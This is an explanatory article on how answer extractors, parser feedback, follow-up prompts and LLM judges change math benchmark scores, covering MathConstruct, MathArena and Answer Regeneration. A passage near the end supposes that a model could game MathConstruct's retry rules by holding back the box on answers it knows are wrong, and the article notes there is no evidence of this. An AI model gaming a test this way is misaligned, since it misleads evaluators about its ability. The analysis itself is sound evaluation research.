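Lyu also checked the result using Claude models, which shared no code with the fixed extractor. Two of them read 2,720 responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. When the extractor had found a letter, the Claude models reported the same one 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all responses, they found an answer that the extractor had missed. When the extractor had found nothing, the answers they found were correct more often in the trained models' responses.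 Based on the Claude models' readings, the format share was 77%. The sample was too small to tell whether this really differs from 82%, and no person has read the responses.

The 82% depends on which extractors are used. Nearly all the reported gain came from extractors that look for a boxed answer first, although the projects that wrote them don't use them on these tests. For Qwen's evaluator, which also searches the text for a letter, the share was 56%. Lyu pooled only cases with a clearly positive reported gain. Including every case with a gain or loss lowers the share to 75%.

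On mathematics, by contrast, the format gain was close to zero. For MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable responses contained a box, both before and after training. The average gain on these tests was 9.7 points with extractors that read only the box and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. Extractors that fall back on the last number in the text gave smaller gains than the fixed extractor, so they understated the improvement.

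This is consistent with the large effect of format rewards on MATH-500. If a base model repeats itself and never answers, and training gets it to finish, the new correct answers will count as a real gain under the fixed extractor. Lyu saw this in a pilot on MMLU with a different prompt. The fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses and 24% of the trained model's, and the format share was only 31%. With the study's two main prompts, the same pair of models had format shares of 88% and 86%.

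The 82% also isn't an estimate for published results, because Lyu didn't use the original teams' prompts or settings. The MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B do suggest where the uncertainty lies, however:

| Source of the scores | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published with the trained model | 38.0% | 56.6% | 18.6 |
| Lyu's responses, box only | 24.0% | 55.8% | 31.8 |
| Lyu's responses, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |

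The trained model's three scores are within 2 points of each other, while the base model's differ by up to 30. Chandak and colleagues suspected this pattern, in which a better test raises the base model's score and barely affects the trained model's. The published scores come from different questions and prompts, so the table can't show how much of the 18.6 points came from answer format.

The result also didn't hold for the one larger pair that had enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a method called DAPO. Its format share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The larger base model boxed its answer 99.2% of the time when asked to, and the trained version seldom used a box when not asked, so the two differed much less in where they wrote their answers. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the main finding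 to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A single pair can't show whether size, the training method or the particular base model made the difference.

A fixed extractor can also fail when training leads a model to write answers that the extractor cannot parse. In a pilot with 100 questions, the measured accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B model fell by 19 points after training. But the extractor could parse only 53 of the trained model's responses, compared with 80 of the base model's. Among the parsed responses, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.8%.

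## MathConstruct: telling models why their answers could not be read

MathConstruct, a benchmark that Balunović and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT released in 2025, gives a model up to three chances to write a readable answer, while most mathematics benchmarks give it one. If the scoring program can't read a reply, it sends the model a message that explains the fault and repeats the format instructions, without indicating whether the answer was correct. The paper reports that this parser feedback improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 15%, and recommends that hard mathematics benchmarks provide it as a rule. But a model that receives the message can also solve the problem again, so a higher score may include new solutions as well as answers that were already correct but unreadable.

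MathConstruct has 121 problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Each asks for an object with certain properties, such as a matrix, a set of sequences or a placement of rooks on a chessboard. Most of these problems have many valid answers, so the checker tests whether the object meets the problem's conditions instead of comparing it with a reference answer. This avoids having to decide whether 2√2 matches √8, but parsing is harder because an answer can be a table with hundreds of entries.

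Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 contest problems, picked 158 and then discarded 37. Of the remaining 121, 54 are in number theory, 41 in combinatorics, 22 in algebra and 4 in geometry. For 56, any object that meets the conditions is a correct answer. Another 30 come from problems about a maximum or minimum, and the model has to produce an object that reaches it. For 17, the contest required a proof that infinitely many solutions exist, and MathConstruct requires a fixed number of examples instead. The other 18 come from problems that require finding every solution.

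MathConstruct changes the numbers in its problems to make 455 variants, nearly four per problem, and reports two scores. Average accuracy is the share of a problem's variants that a model solves, averaged over all problems. Robust accuracy counts a problem only if the model solves every variant, so format errors lower this score more. Suppose a model knows the general solution to a problem with four variants, but each of its answers has a one in ten chance of being unreadable. Its expected score is 90% on average accuracy but only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, on robust accuracy. The results below are all average accuracies.

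### Writing out a matrix

One MathConstruct problem asks for an n by n matrix of rank at most 3, with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. It comes from a problem in the 2012 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which asked only for the smallest possible rank. A model could guess that answer, 3, without constructing a matrix.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of simple pieces that add up to it, where each piece is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. One solution is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. For n = 4, this gives

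$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the diagonal i equals j, so the entry is 0. Everywhere else the entry is the square of a nonzero whole number, so it is positive. For the rank, expand the square:

$$(i-j)^2 = i^2 \cdot 1 + (-2i)\cdot j + 1 \cdot j^2.$$

Each of the three terms is a number that depends only on the row times a number that depends only on the column. The matrix is therefore the sum of three matrices of rank at most 1, so its rank is at most 3. The same formula works for every n.

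An n by n matrix can't have rank above n, so the rank condition only matters from n = 4. The benchmark uses larger values, from 6 to 20 in the code printed in the paper. At n = 20, a model that has found the formula still has to write out 400 entries. Balunović and colleagues consider this step trivial once a model has the right idea, and mathematically it is, but the model can still get any entry wrong, and the length gives it a good reason to abbreviate.

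### Four replies that fail

The instructions for this problem ask for a LaTeX array inside a box and show a three by three example. For n = 4, a correct reply ends with

`\boxed{\begin{array}{cccc}0 & 1 & 4 & 9 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 9 & 4 & 1 & 0\end{array}}`

and the parser turns this into a list of four rows with four numbers each. The replies in the next table all fail. The messages are in shortened form.

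| What the model writes | What rejects it | Message | Another attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct array with no box around it | Extractor | No `\boxed` content found | Yes |
| A boxed array with the first row `0 & 1 & \dots & 9` | Parser | Expected a number or expression, got `\dots` | Yes |
| A boxed array with three rows, `0 & 1 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 4 & 1 & 0` | Checker | The number of rows is not 4 | No |
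| A boxed array that begins `1 & 1 & 4 & 9` and is otherwise correct | Checker | Some diagonal elements are not zero | No |

The three-row matrix is a correct answer for n = 3, and a teacher might treat the wrong size as a careless slip. The parser tests only whether the reply is a matrix of numbers, so it accepts this one. The checker tests the size and labels such errors "incorrect length", but in the standard test its messages aren't sent to the model. A model that leaves off the last row of a 20 by 20 matrix therefore scores zero without a retry, while a model that writes no matrix at all gets up to two more attempts.

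The checker tests the matrix's size, diagonal, off-diagonal entries and rank, in that order, and stops at the first failure. The code that Balunović and colleagues print mistakenly includes the diagonal when it tests whether the off-diagonal entries are positive. Any matrix that passes the diagonal test has zeros on its diagonal, so it would fail the next test. The mistake is probably only in the printed listing, because the formula in the main text excludes the diagonal and the team tested its checkers on its own solutions.

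### How the parser reads a reply

In the paper, "parser" covers every step before the checker, including extraction. The extractor reads only the contents of the box, so a correct matrix elsewhere in the reply gets no credit. The parser then deletes stray characters and commands such as `\left` and `\right`, which only adjust the size of brackets.

The remaining text must fit one of seven types. Integers, decimals, fractions, text strings and LaTeX expressions are the five simple types. The other two, lists and matrices, contain simple elements or further lists. The parser determines which simple type a problem calls for, apparently from the benchmark's own solution, and rejects an answer of a different type. Dots anywhere in a list or matrix of numbers also count as an error, one of the most common the team saw.

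Lists are hard to parse because a comma can separate two elements or belong to one of them. For the list of pairs `(1, 2), (3, 4)`, the parser reads up to the first comma and gets `(1`, which is not a valid number, list or matrix. It then extends the piece to the next comma and gets `(1, 2)`, a valid list. It saves this as the first element and continues with the rest. For a matrix, it splits the array at the double backslashes that end each row and reads each row as a list.

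Models also tend to add extra brackets, for example `((1, 2, 3))` instead of `1, 2, 3`. The parser takes the expected nesting depth from the reference solution and adjusts the reply to match, here by removing a pair of brackets. If it can't easily adjust the reply, it returns an error that includes the correct depth.

When the parser fails, the model gets a message with the error, the request "Please format your reply accurately" and the original format instructions. The program sends this message at most twice per problem. It uses the same wording when the reply contained no answer, so a model that got stuck halfway through its solution is also asked to improve its formatting.

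Balunović and colleagues tested whether the format was clear by giving a language model the solution to each problem. The model could then pass every problem, which is good evidence that the instructions could be followed. They also read the parser's output in many runs and concluded that "model performance does not depend on the parser's behavior". This is plausible if it means that the parser seldom misreads a well-formed answer, but o3-mini's score depended heavily on what happened after the parser rejected an answer.

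### Corrected problems and corrected scores

In September 2025 the team checked the benchmark again. It removed five problems, reducing the total from 126 to 121, and corrected the checkers of five others. The published accuracy of o3-mini rose from 53.77% to 60.54%.

The ten problems can't fully explain this increase. Even if the model had originally scored zero on all ten and then got full marks on the five with new checkers, its accuracy would have risen only to 60.1%, slightly below the published figure. The team probably also reran the model or changed its settings.

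A Stanford database of the results that Balunović and colleagues released has two entries for o3-mini, one with 59.6% of the individual variants solved and the other with 45.3%. The higher-scoring entry is labeled "high", presumably for the model's high reasoning setting, and is most likely the source of the published 60.54%.

The database also covers GPT-5, which came out after the first tests. The older figures below are averages over problems and the newer ones are shares of all variants, so small differences between the columns mean little:

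| Model | Average accuracy, 126 problems | Share of the 455 variants solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting | not tested | 81.1% |
| o3-mini, high setting in the database | 53.8% | 59.6% |
| o1 | 41.3% | 44.6% |
| QwQ, preview version | 13.9% | 13.4% |

Balunović and colleagues found in February 2025 that no model without extended reasoning solved more than 12% of the problems. When a model is as accurate as GPT-5, a few faulty checkers can account for a large share of its remaining errors. Parser feedback doesn't help with these errors, because the parser could already read the answers.

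### What changed after parser feedback

Balunović and colleagues sorted the failures of o3-mini and QwQ into their five error types, before and after feedback. They present the results as a bar chart without printed values, and the text gives only a few numbers, so the changes are mostly a matter of direction:

| Error type | Before and after feedback |
|---|---|
| Unparseable | Frequent for o3-mini at first, with a clear improvement after feedback; no improvement for QwQ |
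| No solution (no box, or no answer) | Frequent for both models at first; feedback led to an answer in many cases |
| Reject (premise rejection) | 10% of QwQ's errors |
| Format | No separate result in the text |
| Incorrect | Can't fall, because these replies get no feedback |

However, parser feedback can increase the number of incorrect answers. If a model first gives no answer and then a readable wrong one, the result changes from "no solution" to "incorrect" and the score stays at zero. A model can't lose credit for a correct answer, because the program never requests a replacement for an answer it has already read. Feedback can therefore only raise a model's score or leave it unchanged.

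QwQ's premise rejections are mathematical mistakes, so better formatting can't fix them as it can a missing bracket. If 10% of its errors were rejections, then roughly one in twelve of its replies wrongly stated that no solution existed. When QwQ answers "no solution" where the parser requires a list of numbers, the feedback will describe a type or format error. That feedback could still help by accident, because it repeats that the benchmark requires a list.

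Balunović and colleagues take QwQ's lack of improvement as evidence that it couldn't understand and follow instructions. They may be right, but the total number of unparseable answers can't establish this. If 20 of 100 replies were unparseable and another 20 contained no answer, feedback could lead the model to repair ten of the unparseable answers and to give unparseable answers in ten of the replies that had none. The total would still be 20, even though the model had followed the instructions in half of the cases where it had an answer to repair. Researchers would have to follow each reply through the rounds to tell these possibilities apart.

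QwQ's limit of 16,000 tokens per reply may also have contributed. A model that needs more than that to finish a problem will run out again on the second attempt, regardless of the parser's feedback.

### Fifteen percent or fifteen points

The paper reports o3-mini's improvement as "+15%" but doesn't give its accuracy before feedback, so the number can be read two ways. Assuming a final accuracy of 60.5%, o3-mini started at about 45.5% if the gain is 15 percentage points, or at about 52.6% if the gain is 15% of its starting accuracy. In the second case, it gained only 7.9 points.

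Balunović and colleagues tend to express other differences in percentage points. They describe o3-mini's lead over o1 as a "12% margin", where the scores are 53.77% and 41.34%, a difference of 12.4 points. In relative terms, o3-mini's score is 30% higher. For relative changes, such as the effect of letting models run code, the paper uses words like "double".

o3-mini therefore very likely gained about 15 points, or about 68 of the 455 variants. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because the same "+15%" appears in the first version, which had 126 problems and a final score of 53.77% for o3-mini. Either the recalculated gain again rounded to 15, or the team didn't update the figure and it describes a rise from about 39% to 54%. The 45.3% in the Stanford database probably doesn't confirm a starting score of 45.5%, because that entry appears to be a separate run at a different reasoning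 setting.

Balunović and colleagues published the chart's raw results in their code repository, so anyone could answer the question by scoring only the first replies.

### Where o1 used its second chance

The paper also compares accuracy with the number of tokens a model wrote on a problem. For OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, accuracy fell steadily as responses got longer, probably because the models wrote more on harder problems. For o1, accuracy rose again to 35% near 40,000 tokens. Balunović and colleagues attribute this rise to problems that o1 solved after the first round of feedback.

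The length of o1's output suggests that it did a good deal of further reasoning after receiving that feedback. Each reply was limited to 32,000 tokens, so a total of 40,000 must include at least 8,000 written after the first reply. Copying out an answer rarely takes that many, since all but one of the benchmark's own solutions have fewer than 4,000 characters and a token usually covers more than one character.

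o1 could have used that reasoning to check an old answer before restating it. But if it had used its whole allowance without reaching an answer, it had to solve the problem again or guess. In those cases the extra accuracy came from a longer attempt at the mathematics, even though the message only asked for better formatting.

Even with a second allowance, o1 solved only 35% of these problems, compared with 44.6% of all variants, so they were presumably hard.

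### Feedback from the checker

In another experiment, o3-mini received the checker's messages in addition to the parser's. Its accuracy was 66.94%, compared with 60.54% with parser feedback alone. The difference of 6.4 points is nearly eight of the 121 problems, or about a sixth of those that o3-mini still failed with parser feedback alone. Some of the difference may be chance, because the team sampled replies with some randomness, so results vary a little between runs.

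The checker's messages reveal more than the parser's because they depend on whether the answer is right. The parser accepts any matrix in the required form without sending a message, even if the matrix is nonsense. A message from the checker shows that the answer is wrong, which condition it failed, and sometimes by how much. For the matrix problem, one possible message gives the rank of the model's matrix and states that it is greater than 3.

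A number theory problem shows how useful such a message can be. It asks for 32 pairs of positive whole numbers (x, y), with x smaller than y, such that

$$\sqrt[3]{7x^2 - 13xy + 7y^2} = |x - y| + 1.$$

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found several correct pairs, including (7, 13) and (71, 91), whose differences are 6 and 20. It didn't find the general rule for the differences, so it made up more differences by multiplying earlier ones by 3 or 10. This produced (5014, 5314), with a difference of 300. For that pair, the expression under the root equals 27,274,396, but it should equal 301³, or 27,270,901. The checker's message was that the cube root of 27,274,396 is not an integer.

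The main test gave only parser feedback, so the model didn't receive this message. The parser could read the list, so its feedback couldn't have helped. With the checker's message, the model could have found the faulty pair and worked out that multiplying the differences doesn't work. In the same test, o1 found that the differences 6, 12, 20, 30 are products of consecutive whole numbers, derived a formula for x and y, and solved every variant without the checker's help.

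With enough rounds, a model can use a checker to search for an answer by trial and error. Balunović and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, with access to a Python interpreter, wrote its own checker. It had to place 22 rooks on a 22 by 22 board, one in each row and column, so that no five by five square was empty. It put the rook in row i at column (a·i mod 22) + 1 and tried a = 3. Its program found an empty five by five square, so it tried a = 7, which also failed, and then a = 9, which worked. The model needed a sensible family of placements to search through, but it didn't need to know in advance which one would work.

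In this example the model had to write the test, which is part of solving the problem, whereas checker feedback supplies it. After early trials in which models couldn't write correct checkers for their own answers, Balunović and colleagues used this feedback to estimate the most a model could gain by writing them. They regard access to the true checker as unrealistic, and neither contestants nor models in the main test have it. The 66.94% therefore measures a different task, in which the model can correct its answer against the conditions used to grade it.

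A faulty checker also does more harm when the model sees its messages. Besides marking a correct answer wrong, its messages prompt the model to change that answer, and the model may use its remaining attempts to look for a mistake that doesn't exist. The September corrections show that checkers can be faulty despite the team's reviews and tests, since five had needed repair.

### Should parser feedback be standard?

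Balunović and colleagues argue that without parser feedback, evaluators risk underestimating what models can do as problems become more complex. This is convincing for answers that are present but unreadable. A model that builds a correct matrix but fails to box it has done the mathematics, and one short message can recover its answer. Feedback also lets the model make the correction itself, whereas a more tolerant parser has to infer the intended answer.

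The results don't show that o3-mini's gain came only from such cases. The program sent the same kind of message when a reply contained no answer, and MathConstruct notes that feedback encouraged models to "try again or make an educated guess". The token limit, 16,000 for most models, applied to each reply separately, so a model that used all three replies could write up to 48,000 tokens, while one that boxed a wrong answer in its first reply was limited to 16,000.

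A simple calculation shows how much repeated attempts could contribute. Let p be the share of first replies with a readable correct answer and u the share with no readable answer. Suppose that no unreadable reply contains a correct answer, so there is nothing to rescue, and that each new attempt has the same chances as the first. With up to two more attempts, the accuracy is

$$A = p + up + u^2p = p(1 + u + u^2).$$

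With p = 45.5% and u = 26%, this gives about 60%, the same improvement that o3-mini made. The problems that produce unreadable replies are probably harder than average, so new attempts would succeed less often and u would have to be larger. But accuracy would also rise from 45.5% to about 60% if 15% of the first replies contained a correct answer that the parser couldn't read, and the model simply rewrote each one.

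Both explanations are probably partly right. The frequent unparseable answers in o3-mini's first replies suggest that rewriting played a large part, because those replies did contain an answer. Telling the two apart requires comparing the mathematical content of successive replies. Asking the model only to restate its existing answer would reduce the ambiguity.

An answer that can't be parsed may also be mathematically incomplete. If a model has the formula (i − j)² and writes dots in the first row of the matrix, filling in the missing entries is routine. If Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had boxed its correct pairs followed by dots, the parser would have returned the same error. To correct the answer, however, the model would have had to find the remaining pairs, which it didn't know how to do.

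The rules also reward a model for holding back an answer. A readable wrong answer ends the attempt, while a reply without a box leads to another one. In an extreme case, a model could recognise all its wrong answers and leave out the box whenever it had one. Then u equals 1 − p, and the formula becomes

$$A = 1 - (1-p)^3.$$

A model that solves 40% of the problems in one attempt would score 78%, again assuming its chances stay the same each time. No current evidence suggests that models did this deliberately in MathConstruct. But models differ in how readily they commit to an answer, and these rules favor models that get stuck and give no answer over those that guess early.

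The parser takes the expected depth of a list from the reference solution, so it can remove extra brackets that a parser without this information might reject. This is reasonable, since the brackets don't affect the mathematics and the format instructions normally make the depth clear. But the number of format errors then depends on how much the parser can correct silently before it sends a message. A stricter parser would send more messages and give more models a fresh token allowance, so the same models could end up with different scores after feedback.

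Parser feedback could also affect the comparison between o3-mini and o1. In the Stanford database, o3-mini solved 59.6% of the variants and o1 solved 44.6%, a lead of 15 points. If feedback added about 15 points to o3-mini's score, its first replies were about as accurate as o1's final answers, and its lead without feedback would have been about the size of o1's own gain from feedback. On the scores from before the corrections, o3-mini led by only 12.4 points, so without feedback o1 would have come out ahead unless its own gain was more than about 2.6 points. The paper's main table gives only the scores after feedback. Adding the accuracy of the first replies would show how much of each model's score depended on another attempt.

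## MathArena and answer regeneration: asking again only for the answer

A model that receives MathConstruct's feedback can solve the problem again. MathConstruct's creators also run MathArena, a public website that tests models on new mathematics problems. There, when an answer is badly formatted, they ask the model to repeat the answer in a box and not to work on the problem again.

MathArena started with competitions for school and university students. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. The team tests models soon after each competition, before the problems can enter their training data. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on two of the main competitions, and the team moved on to questions from new research papers, which required changes to the scoring program.

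### Why small competitions need careful scoring

Most of the competitions that ask for a final answer have 30 problems, and each model answers every problem four times. If the parser can't read any of a model's four answers to one problem, the model loses 3.3 points on that competition and 0.8 points on its average over the four main competitions. GPT-5 led the second-placed model, Grok 4 Fast, by only 0.7 points on that average.

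The original parser converts the contents of the box into a SymPy expression, and SymPy compares it with the reference answer. Balunovic and colleagues considered ordinary parsing accurate enough for a large benchmark but not for one this small, so they added two checks. One is a review screen with three warnings:

| Warning | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The response is suspiciously short | If this happens often, considers running the model through another provider, since the current one probably limits response length |
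| The parser reported an error | Reads the response |
| The correct answer appears in the reasoning, but the parser did not extract it | Reads the response |

The third warning can reveal correct answers that the parser missed, but not wrong answers that it accepted. A person also has to judge each case, because a model may mention the right number and then give a different final answer.

The other check can catch both correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each answer matches the reference, and a person inspects every case where its verdict differs from the parser's. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the 2026 paper on the platform, the two verdicts differ on fewer than 1% of answers. For a model with 120 responses to a competition, that is about one response, so inspecting every such case is practical. The check misses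 answers that the parser and Gemini misjudge in the same way.

The published instructions for this judge are stricter than the parser's rules. They allow only trivial formatting differences, such as punctuation, so a judge that followed them literally would reject 2√2 when the correct answer is √8. This strictness does little harm when a person settles each disagreement, but it would make the judge a poor replacement for the parser.

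### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing boxes

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in a box, no matter how detailed the prompt was. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists this as a case of "underelicitation", where the test conditions make a model look weaker than it is. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% over the four main competitions, but a parser that read only boxed answers would have scored it close to zero.

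The team solved the problem with a follow-up message, which it then adopted for all models. The message says that the last reply lacked a final answer in the required format and tells the model to report the answer again in a box. It also tells the model, "Do not reason about the problem again or use tools". The model should only extract the answer from its earlier reasoning, or write `\boxed{None}` if it never found one. The message adds that the scorer reads only the final reply and ignores boxes in the model's reasoning stage.

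The option to answer "None" separates failing to format an answer from failing to find one, which MathConstruct's feedback does not distinguish. If a model solved the speed problem and ended with "The speed is 3/4", it can write `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}` and get the point. If it got stuck halfway, it should write "None" and score zero.

Because a follow-up is sent after the model has finished, it also can't affect the mathematics in the first attempt, whereas rewording the original prompt can. The prompts in the 2025 paper told models to reason step by step. When the team tested Gemini 3 Flash, a later Google model, it scored well below the result Google had reported and failed some fairly easy problems while solving harder ones. The phrase "think step by step" was making it stop reasoning too early. Its performance improved significantly without the phrase, and the team removed the phrase from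 all its prompts.

### From a parser to a judge

The research questions are in ArXivMath, a benchmark that draws them from recently published papers and has a new edition nearly every month. Each question has a single final answer. One from December 2025 is to find what share of a network's points one may have to delete to remove every cycle, given certain limits on the network's connections. Any of the parsers described so far could read the answer, 3/7.

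Other answers are harder for a program to parse. The rules used since August 2026 to choose ArXivMath questions allow exact constants, formulas, finite sets, ordered tuples, intervals and lists of exceptional cases. A parser needs to handle each of these types, and a formula can also depend on information in the question.

Suppose the reference answer is (−1)ⁿ and a model writes cos(πn). The two are equal for every whole number n, but not for n = 1/2. SymPy allows n to be any complex number unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so it would find that the formulas differ in general and wrongly reject the answer. Reading a formula can also require context, because the brackets in n(n + 1) normally mean multiplication, while those in f(n + 1) usually mean that f is a function. A programmer can add a rule for each case, but the next edition of a competition will bring new notation that needs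 more rules.

The team found that the parser became "increasingly brittle" as problems got harder, and that people had to intervene more often. Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, likewise propose replacing symbolic comparison with an LLM judge because symbolic comparison handles varied notation and answer formats poorly.

In August 2026 MathArena made the LLM judge its main scorer, with instructions to accept mathematically equivalent expressions. The team tested the judge on stored responses from all earlier editions of ArXivMath, and it agreed with the established labels on 99.65% of them. Using stored responses was a good way to isolate the effect of the scorer, because the August edition also had harder questions and gave models tools for computation, which could also have affected scores.

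A disagreement rate of 0.35% is about one response in 286. If a model answers each of the August edition's 57 questions once, the judge would make a mistake in about one of every five such evaluations. Chance affects the score far more with so few questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.0% on that edition, with a 95% confidence interval from 76.9% to 95.0%.

*Beyond Benchmarks* calls the judge's accuracy "essentially perfect", and the test supports this for the older questions. The judge now scores harder questions, on which its error rate could be higher. The established labels are also imperfect evidence, because people mainly read the answers on which the parser and an earlier judge disagreed. If the old and new judges make the same mistakes, some of the new judge's errors will match the labels and be counted as correct.

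### Answers that a judge can't recover

A capable judge removes the need to write a grammar for every kind of mathematical object and update it when a model uses new notation. Boxing the answer also matters less, since a judge that sees the whole reply can extract the answer from "The speed is 3/4". Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's formatting failures would then need no second request.

However, a judge can't supply an answer that the model never gave. MathArena had missing answers in two cases because of how it ran the models. The service that provided the Chinese GLM models ended idle requests after several minutes, so the models failed to respond to difficult problems that took longer. Claude Opus 4.6 often reached its limit of 128,000 tokens on a set of hard competition problems, until the team turned on a setting labeled as outdated in the software. In both cases, the remedy was to run the model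 properly, since asking it to restate its answer wouldn't have helped if it hadn't found one.

Unclear replies also remain a problem. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark asks models to prove false statements, and a judge decides whether each model claims to have a proof, admits it has none, or notices that the statement is false. The team had four language models judge the same responses. For 10 of the 11 models tested, the choice of judge changed the score by at most 2.3 points. The score of the eleventh, Muse Spark Open, rose by 5.0 to 7.5 points under the three stronger judges because some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete. Judging these responses is harder than comparing final answers, but a final answer such as "3/4, or possibly 3" would create the same difficulty.

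### Answer Regeneration

MathArena asks the model to restate its answer only when the first one is badly formatted. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose asking every time. Their method, Answer Regeneration, adds the cue "Answer:" after the original prompt and the model's whole output, then has the same model continue the text. The model runs in non-reasoning mode, so it should write a short answer without another long solution. For the speed problem, it would continue from its own calculation and the cue "Answer:" by writing "3/4". Only this new text is scored.

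On multiple-choice tests, the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D after the cue and takes the most likely letter, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

Jo and colleagues tested five models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Three were from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The other two were DeepSeek reasoning models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen3. Each could write up to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, the researchers compared regeneration with four extraction rules:

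| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek, Llama 8B | DeepSeek, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, strict | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Harness, flexible | 33.3% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 54.8% | 85.8% |
| Phrases such as "the answer is" | 89.6% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Answer Regeneration | 95.0% | 93.8% | 91.1% | 76.0% | 91.1% |

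Regeneration gave the highest score for every model except Qwen3-8B. Compared with the best rule for each model, it added 1.5 points for Qwen3-32B, 1.6 for Qwen3-14B, 6.8 for the Llama-based DeepSeek model and 5.3 for the other DeepSeek model. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.8 points.

These differences understate regeneration's practical advantage, because no single rule is best for all five models. The flexible rule works well for the Llama-based model but fails badly on the Qwen3 series. Under the two rules that work well for Qwen3, the Llama-based model scores 13 and 21 points lower than it does with regeneration. Regeneration avoids the need to choose a rule for each model and needs little adjustment. For GSM8K, the researchers only removed LaTeX commands such as `\boxed` from the new text.

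Some of the rules are weak baselines, though. Qwen3-8B scored 19.3% under the flexible rule, but 90.37% in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which took the last number in each response. This gap probably comes from the details of the pattern or the prompt. The rule with a requested format also used a different prompt, so its results include any effect the instruction had on the model's reasoning.

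The researchers then had people check the GSM8K cases where regeneration and rule-based extraction gave different results. Regeneration was correct in 16.3% of them, extraction in 6.1%, and neither in more than three quarters. These percentages would fit 8 and 3 correct out of 49 cases. If the sample was that small, a difference of this size would arise by chance about 23% of the time. The check favours regeneration, but it is much weaker evidence than the table.

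Regeneration also beat the best rule on multiple-choice tests, by 1.2 to 5.0 points on MMLU and 0.3 to 8.1 points on MMLU-Pro. With the best rules, Qwen3-14B scored higher on MMLU than Qwen3-32B. Regeneration reversed the order, which the researchers take as a sign of accuracy because larger models in a series are usually better. Their inference is reasonable, but the reversal isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because a benchmark should be able to show when a larger model is worse.

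Jo and colleagues preferred regeneration to an LLM judge partly because their judges were unreliable. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with lists of accepted answers, Qwen3-32B scored 55.3% when a program compared its regenerated answers with those lists. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers, it accepted only 3.1%, while the Llama-based DeepSeek model accepted 93.9% of them. Less than a year later, MathArena reached the opposite conclusion about judges, with newer models and a narrower task. Evaluators therefore need to test the particular judge before relying on it.

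### Can a restatement change the answer?

A second reply is a restatement only if it contains the answer the model had already given. MathConstruct, MathArena and Answer Regeneration differ in how much they encourage the model to do anything else:

| | MathConstruct | MathArena's follow-up | Answer Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the program asks | After an unreadable reply | After a formatting error | After every response |
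| What the model receives | The error and the format instructions | A request to repeat the answer | Its own output and the cue "Answer:" |
| Further work on the problem | Allowed | Forbidden by the message | Limited by the non-reasoning mode |
| If there was no answer | The model can try again or guess | The model should write "None" | The model still has to answer |

The answer can change under all three. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer may differ from one the model stated explicitly, but they don't report how often this happens.

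In their GSM8K results for Qwen3-8B, searching for phrases such as "the answer is" scored 91.9% and regeneration scored 91.1%, a difference of about ten of the 1,319 problems. In at least that many cases, the phrase search's answer was marked correct and the regenerated one wasn't. Sometimes the search may have picked up a correct number that wasn't the model's conclusion, or the scorer may have misread the new text. Otherwise, the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The number of changes could be much higher, because changes in the other direction cancel out in the total.

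Unfinished responses are a clearer case. On MMLU, between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's responses ended before the reasoning was complete, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. Regeneration produced the correct answer for more of these than the best rules did, which the researchers count as an advantage. But when the reasoning contains no final answer, the model has to choose one for the first time.

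New answers like these could explain the whole MMLU gain for some models. Qwen3-8B gained 1.2 points, and 6.2% of its responses were unfinished. The best rule found a correct answer in 42.1% of those, and raising that share to about 61% would be enough to produce the gain. The model scores 72.2% on MMLU with no reasoning, but the unfinished questions are probably harder than average, so regeneration may not have reached 61%. New answers can't fully explain the gain for Qwen3-32B, which was 5.0 points, because correct answers for all its unfinished responses would have added only 1.8.

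Other evidence suggests that the model mostly reads the answer from its earlier text. When the researchers used smaller models for the "Answer:" step, MMLU scores were generally similar. If the step required much new problem-solving, the smaller models should have done noticeably worse. Guessing is also much less effective on GSM8K than on MMLU, because the answer can be any number instead of one of four letters. The GSM8K improvements are therefore more likely to come from answers that the rules had missed.

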